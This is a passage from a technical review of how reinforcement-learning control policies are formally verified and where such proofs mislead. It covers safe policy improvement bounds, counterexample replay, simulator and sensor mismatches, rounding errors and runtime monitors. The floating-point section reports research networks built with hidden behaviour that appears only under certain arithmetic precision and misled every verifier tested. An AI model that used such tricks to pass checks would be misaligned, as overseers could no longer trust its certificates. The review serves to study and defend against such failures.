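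Large updates can go wrong in two ways. The new policy may enter states where the model is inaccurate because the old policy rarely went there. Or φ may have merged two states that were equivalent under the old policy but are not under the new one. Suppose that 90% of runs reach state A, where a rarely tried action earns 2, and 10% reach state B, where it costs 20. If A and B share a latent state and the learner has only seen the reward of 2, it may switch to this action in both. Its average reward is then

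0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2

although the action is the best one in A.

Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit the ratio between the new and old probability of every action. If D is the largest such ratio and φ stays fixed during the update, then

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

ζ = N (L_R/γ + K_V L_P) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

N is again the average episode length, and K_V limits how quickly values change between latent states. Both losses come from runs of the old policy, so engineers can evaluate the bound before running the new one.

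The theorem holds only if D is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its value, for example from 0.5 to 0.505. With D = 1.005 and episodes of 200 steps, ζ is about 60,000 times the combined loss in the first bracket. If the maximum return is 100, the combined loss would have to be below about 0.000017 to guarantee an improvement whenever the model predicts a gain of more than 1.

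The paper also gives a bound that works in continuous environments for states that share a latent state. The bound can fail for a small fraction of states, and this fraction shrinks as the losses decrease.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, follows the theory only loosely. It builds on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy but doesn't prevent them. PPO's limit is typically 10% or 20%, which is more than the theorem allows at γ = 0.99. DeepSPI also updates φ and the policy at the same time. Its main change to PPO is to subtract the model's prediction errors from the estimated benefit of each action, so that PPO's limits apply to changes in φ as well.

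In a small maze built to cause the merging problem, PPO gave two different cells the same representation and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI kept them apart and earned about 8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI had better overall scores than both plain PPO and PPO with the extra losses from DeepMDP, and it predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP. These experiments show that the method helps learning, but they do not provide verified policies. Storm could not check the Atari models because their latent states are lists of real numbers.

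Delgrange and colleagues also tested DreamSPI, a variant that trains the policy on runs that the model simulates. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the baselines.

### A proposal for foundation world models

In February 2026, Delgrange proposed extending this work to environments that change after training. An agent would keep "foundation world models" and reuse them across tasks, with a running estimate of where their predictions can be trusted. A verifier would run throughout training and could reject a policy update or send the agent to collect more data if the estimated safety margin became too small.

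For unfamiliar situations, the proposal adds a language model. Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. The language model would revise the specification and write a small program in PRISM's input language to model the new situation. A model checker such as Storm would check the program and report any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program until it passed. The robot would then use the program to plan, collect new observations and repeat the process.

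The paper contains no experiments, but earlier work demonstrates some parts of the approach, such as learned finite models and combined policies. Gross's earlier experiments also show a language model correcting a policy using Storm's results. Delgrange notes that there is still no practical algorithm that acts on a learned model's predictions while keeping the guarantees of safe policy improvement. He also expects inconsistent programs, slow verification and accumulating errors to be obstacles.

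Storm can check whether the language model's program has the required property, but not whether it describes the warehouse correctly. If the program leaves out the forklifts, a plan that leads the robot into their path can still pass. The robot would need a way to measure the program's errors from a few observations, but the existing bounds for latent models can require millions of steps.

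## When a check fails, and when a pass misleads

A counterexample may come from a coarse model, wrong equations of motion or a poor distillation rather than a faulty policy. Wrong equations and a poor distillation can also undermine a successful proof, where they are harder to notice because nobody is looking for a fault.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is spurious if the failure happens only in the verifier's model. Suppose a system starts with x between 0 and 1. The first step replaces x with 1 + x/2, the second replaces the new x with 2x − 0.5, and values above 3 are unsafe. The real system is safe, because x is at most 1.5 after the first step and at most 2.5 after the second. But if the model treats all values from 1 to 2 as one box, the second step can lead from this box to any value between 1.5 and 3.5, so the verifier reports a failure. Splitting the box at 1.6 removes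 the failure, because no starting value leads to the upper part.

Engineers can check whether a counterexample is real by running the policy from the same start state. An SMT solver usually provides that exact state, but a path through boxes gives only a starting box, so engineers have to sample starts from it. If any run fails, the counterexample is real. If none fails, it is probably spurious, but failing starts can be as rare as 12 in 100 million, so only a solver or a finer model can rule out a failure. A counterexample to a probability bound usually consists of many runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit, so engineers check it by estimating the failure rate from simulations.

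Policies with memory need to be replayed from the beginning of an episode because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a verifier may include hidden states that no real sequence of observations could produce.

With a distilled policy, three replays help to locate the fault:

| Replay | Likely cause if the failure disappears | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled policy, exact version of the model's equations | Over-approximation | Refine the boxes |
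| Distilled policy, simulator or real machine | Wrong equations | Correct the model |
| Original network, simulator or real machine | Distillation | Patch or redistill the policy |

If the original network fails too, it needs retraining or the system needs to change.

### Remedies in order of cost

Refining the boxes takes only extra computing time and doesn't change the policy. Halving a cart-pole box along each of its four variables produces 16 boxes, so it helps to split only along the variables that cause the over-approximation.

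Patching a tree also takes little work, as with the extra comparison that repaired toy Pong, but the whole check has to run again afterwards because a new action in one region changes where later steps lead. Retraining takes more work, since the new policy needs a new distillation and a new proof, and it may perform worse. The cart-pole trees that König and colleagues retrained on failures lost about 15% of their average score.

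The last resort is to change the system, for example by fitting stronger brakes. A lower speed limit or a narrower set of starting states may cost less, but it restricts what the system can do.

### Training and verifying in a loop

In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues verify the policy repeatedly during training:

1. Divide the state space into coarse boxes.
2. Train a network with an ordinary algorithm, but give it the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. It then chooses the same action everywhere in the box.
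3. Build a finite model. For each box the policy can reach, compute the action, enclose all possible next states in a new box, and record every existing box that it overlaps.
4. Run a model checker, and stop if all the properties hold.
5. Otherwise, split the boxes where a property fails and continue training.

For the car in the valley, take the box with positions p from 0 to 0.2 and speeds v from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the action is 0.001. The next state is

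p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p)

so p′ lies between 0 and 0.22, and v′ between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the speed, which leaves out some states the car can reach.) The proof depends on these ranges being wide enough. Jin and colleagues compute them with SciPy, a general numerical library whose optimisers can stop at a local optimum, so it would be worth confirming the ranges with interval arithmetic.

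The method does not check whether counterexamples are real, because each one starts from a box of states rather than a single state. A spurious counterexample therefore leads to unnecessary splitting and training. To keep the model small, the method splits only the variables the property mentions. For a property about the car's position, this produces two new boxes instead of four, but it does not narrow the range of speeds, and that range may have caused the spurious counterexample.

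The loop ended with a proof for all 16 combinations of network and property, on six control tasks. For conventionally trained policies, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved the property in only eight cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since Verisig did not support the property in six of the other eight cases. In the remaining two, simulation found violations, so no correct verifier could have proved the property.

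The time for each check hardly depends on the size of the network. For one property of the car, increasing the network from 16 to 200 units per layer raised the time from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds, while Verisig's time rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. Verification was still slow for cart-pole, taking 3,266 seconds per round compared with 135 seconds for training. The policies earned about as much reward as conventional ones.

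A newer loop produces a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) starts with a candidate operating region and enlarges it while improving the policy. It produces a network and the region in which that network passed the statistical tests. It also uses the size of this region to judge the policy before deployment.

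### Letting a rough model direct the search

A model that is too rough for a proof can still help locate failures. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups the states from recorded runs into a small graph, which Storm checks for violations. If Storm finds none, the method searches for them in the simulator by running the policy from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. A set of extra networks estimates how well the recordings cover each state. Where coverage is good, the search shifts the state towards values for which the policy's estimates of future reward are poor, since new kinds of failure are more likely there.

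With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in a maze task and 86 in a second navigation task. Storm alone found 5 to 11 per task. On a third task, simulated insulin dosing, the rival method DRLFuzz found the most violations (100), but its violations were much closer to the recorded data.

Le and colleagues then added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. The model checker, Storm, no longer found violations in the two navigation tasks, but the search still found 63 violations in one and 57 in the other. A team that relied on Storm alone would have approved both policies.

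The search counts a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not the agent hits anything, and a shifted state may be unreachable from any permitted start. These violations therefore also need to be replayed. Le and colleagues give a PAC guarantee that the method will probably not miss a violation, but the guarantee assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state marked as high-risk, which recorded runs cannot ensure.

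### Proving the wrong property

A small slip in a formula can reverse its meaning. Marzari and colleagues' survey contains an example in which a robot faces an obstacle and must not drive forward. Its network gives the scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ to driving forward, turning left and turning right. The survey defines a property by its unacceptable outputs, but the example lists

max(y₁, y₂) > y₀

which describes the outputs that make the robot turn. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but a verifier that received this formula would reject a robot that turns away and approve one that always drives into the obstacle.

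Engineers can catch such mistakes by first checking a few deliberately bad policies. If one of them passes, the property is wrong or too weak. The ten-step cart-pole property is too weak, since alternating between left and right satisfies it. Even if all the bad policies fail, a property that covers only single decisions is not enough to ensure safety, as the unsafe encounters of ACAS Xu show.

### Verifying one policy and running another

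A proof for a distilled policy does not cover the original network, which is why Farooq and Iqbal simulated theirs separately.

A pass can also mislead in Le and colleagues' study, because Storm checks a graph that summarizes the policy instead of the policy itself. In one navigation task, the summary kept the policy's action in 83% of the graph's states. For insulin dosing the figure was only 37%, so a pass would have applied largely to a different policy. Even high agreement does not prove that a pass holds for the original policy.

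The same problem arises if someone retrains or compresses a network after verification, or changes how the software scales the network's inputs. Comparing checksums of the verified and installed files reveals most such changes.

### When "brake" makes the car accelerate

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived conditions under which a car never hits the car ahead, for unlimited time on a single lane. The main requirement is that if both cars brake, the one behind stops in time. A car with speed v that brakes at b metres per second squared needs

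v² / (2b)

metres to stop. At 30 m/s this is 75 metres for b = 6 and 112.5 metres for b = 4. A proof that assumes the stronger brakes could therefore be wrong by 37.5 metres on a wet road.

Prebet and colleagues found a more basic mismatch. In the written specification of their case study, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator supplied with it, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15, so it would speed up. A proof based on the specification would not apply to a policy trained in this simulator.

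The researchers trained a new network that controls acceleration directly. Verification still found 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment, including one that braking could have avoided.

### Sensor readings outside the verified set

The clearest published case on real hardware comes from *Case Study*, in which Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car through corridors using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They proved that seven of 12 networks that use 21 beams keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The proof assumes that each beam returns the true distance to a wall. But a beam that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the sensor then reports no obstacle in that direction.

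Two of the verified networks each completed nine of ten real runs without a crash when most reflective surfaces were covered, but with the surfaces uncovered, one completed none and the other completed two. The remaining five verified networks, trained with a different algorithm, completed 46 of 50 runs safely with the surfaces covered and 45 with them uncovered.

The verifier had to divide the start range into pieces 0.2 cm wide for the two fragile networks, while 0.5 cm was enough for the other five. This was a warning, because needing smaller pieces can mean that a network is more sensitive to its inputs, as Ivanov and colleagues explain. On the car itself, the warning sign is a reading that the sensor model rules out, such as one showing a gap in a solid wall.

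Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the corner, but could not train a network that coped with the missing beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds a model of these false readings so that verification can include them. Cameras raise the same problem. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method for verifying image-based controllers, but notes that real-world use would require further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

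### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers leave out the rounding that happens when a network runs on real hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from run to run. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations.

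*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a program that certifies that small changes to an image cannot change a network's answer. The program is formally verified, but only for networks that use exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search at the standard sizes of change, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

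Murray then altered one network by adding a million to each unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

These networks classify images, but policies use the same arithmetic. If the score for right exceeds the score for left by at least 0.2 throughout a region, normal rounding errors will not change the action, but they might if the margin is only 0.0000001. A closed-loop verifier can allow for this by following both actions wherever the scores are close enough for rounding to change the choice. A policy that chooses different actions in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic for the same recorded states is a warning sign.

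The most direct solution is to verify the code that will run, but current tools are not ready for this. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

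Engineers can also check the assumptions of a proof during operation. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several models of the environment, each with a proof of which actions are safe. The controller then repeats three steps:

1. Discard every model that cannot explain the last observed change of state.
2. Find the actions that are safe in all the remaining models.
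3. Let the policy choose one of these actions.

Suppose one model assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared and another assumes 4. At 30 m/s, the car must at first leave 112.5 metres to stop. Once it has braked at 6, the model that assumes 4 is ruled out and 75 metres are enough. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that gives priority to actions likely to rule out a model, so that the restrictions loosen sooner.

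The controller stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe in all the remaining models. An accurate model is consistent with every observation, so the controller never discards it and only takes actions that are safe in it. In a simulated cruise control task, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration. The method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method with a single model had 204.

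The unknown factor stayed constant within each episode, which matters because the method does not restore discarded models. If the road turns wet after the car has ruled out weak braking, the car no longer has the model it needs. One variant restores all the models at the start of each subtask, which helps only if conditions stay the same during the subtask. If no remaining model fits, the guarantee no longer holds and the machine needs a fallback, such as a safe way to stop.

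Monitors can also raise too many alarms. When Prebet and colleagues compared the simulator with their model, the two differed so often that a strict monitor would have disabled their shield in most states. They relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state was inside the proof's invariant. This kept the shield running, but the monitor no longer detected every departure from the model.

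### What safety authorities ask for

The safety rules for aircraft and cars cover much more than a proof about a policy. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that allows proofs to replace some tests. Developers must justify the assumptions behind a proof and show that the formal property matches the written requirement. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA also asks for evidence about the training data, the intended operating conditions, and the model as it runs on the target hardware. For cars, the standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a working sensor that misreads a shiny wall.

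A closed-loop proof can give strong evidence that a policy meets a requirement in a particular model. The developer needs separate evidence that the requirement is the right one, that the model and sensor assumptions fit the real machine, and that the installed software behaves like the verified policy.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" policy

1. What is the exact property, and does a deliberately bad policy fail it?
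2. Which start states and how many steps does the result cover?
3. Is the result a proof or a statistical bound? If it limits a probability, is that a worst case or an average, and does it include discounting?
4. Are the verified files the ones installed on the machine?
5. If the proof is for a distilled policy, what limits the difference from the original, and is that limit small enough to be useful?
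6. Where do the equations of motion come from, and how large an error do they allow for?
7. Which sensor readings does the proof cover, and does it include missing or false ones?
8. Does the proof allow for rounding on the hardware in use?
9. How many earlier checks failed, and what did the team change before this one passed?
10. Has a second verifier or a proof checker confirmed the result?
11. What checks the assumptions during operation, and what does the machine do if one of them fails?
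12. Which changes to the policy, the machine or its surroundings would require a new proof?
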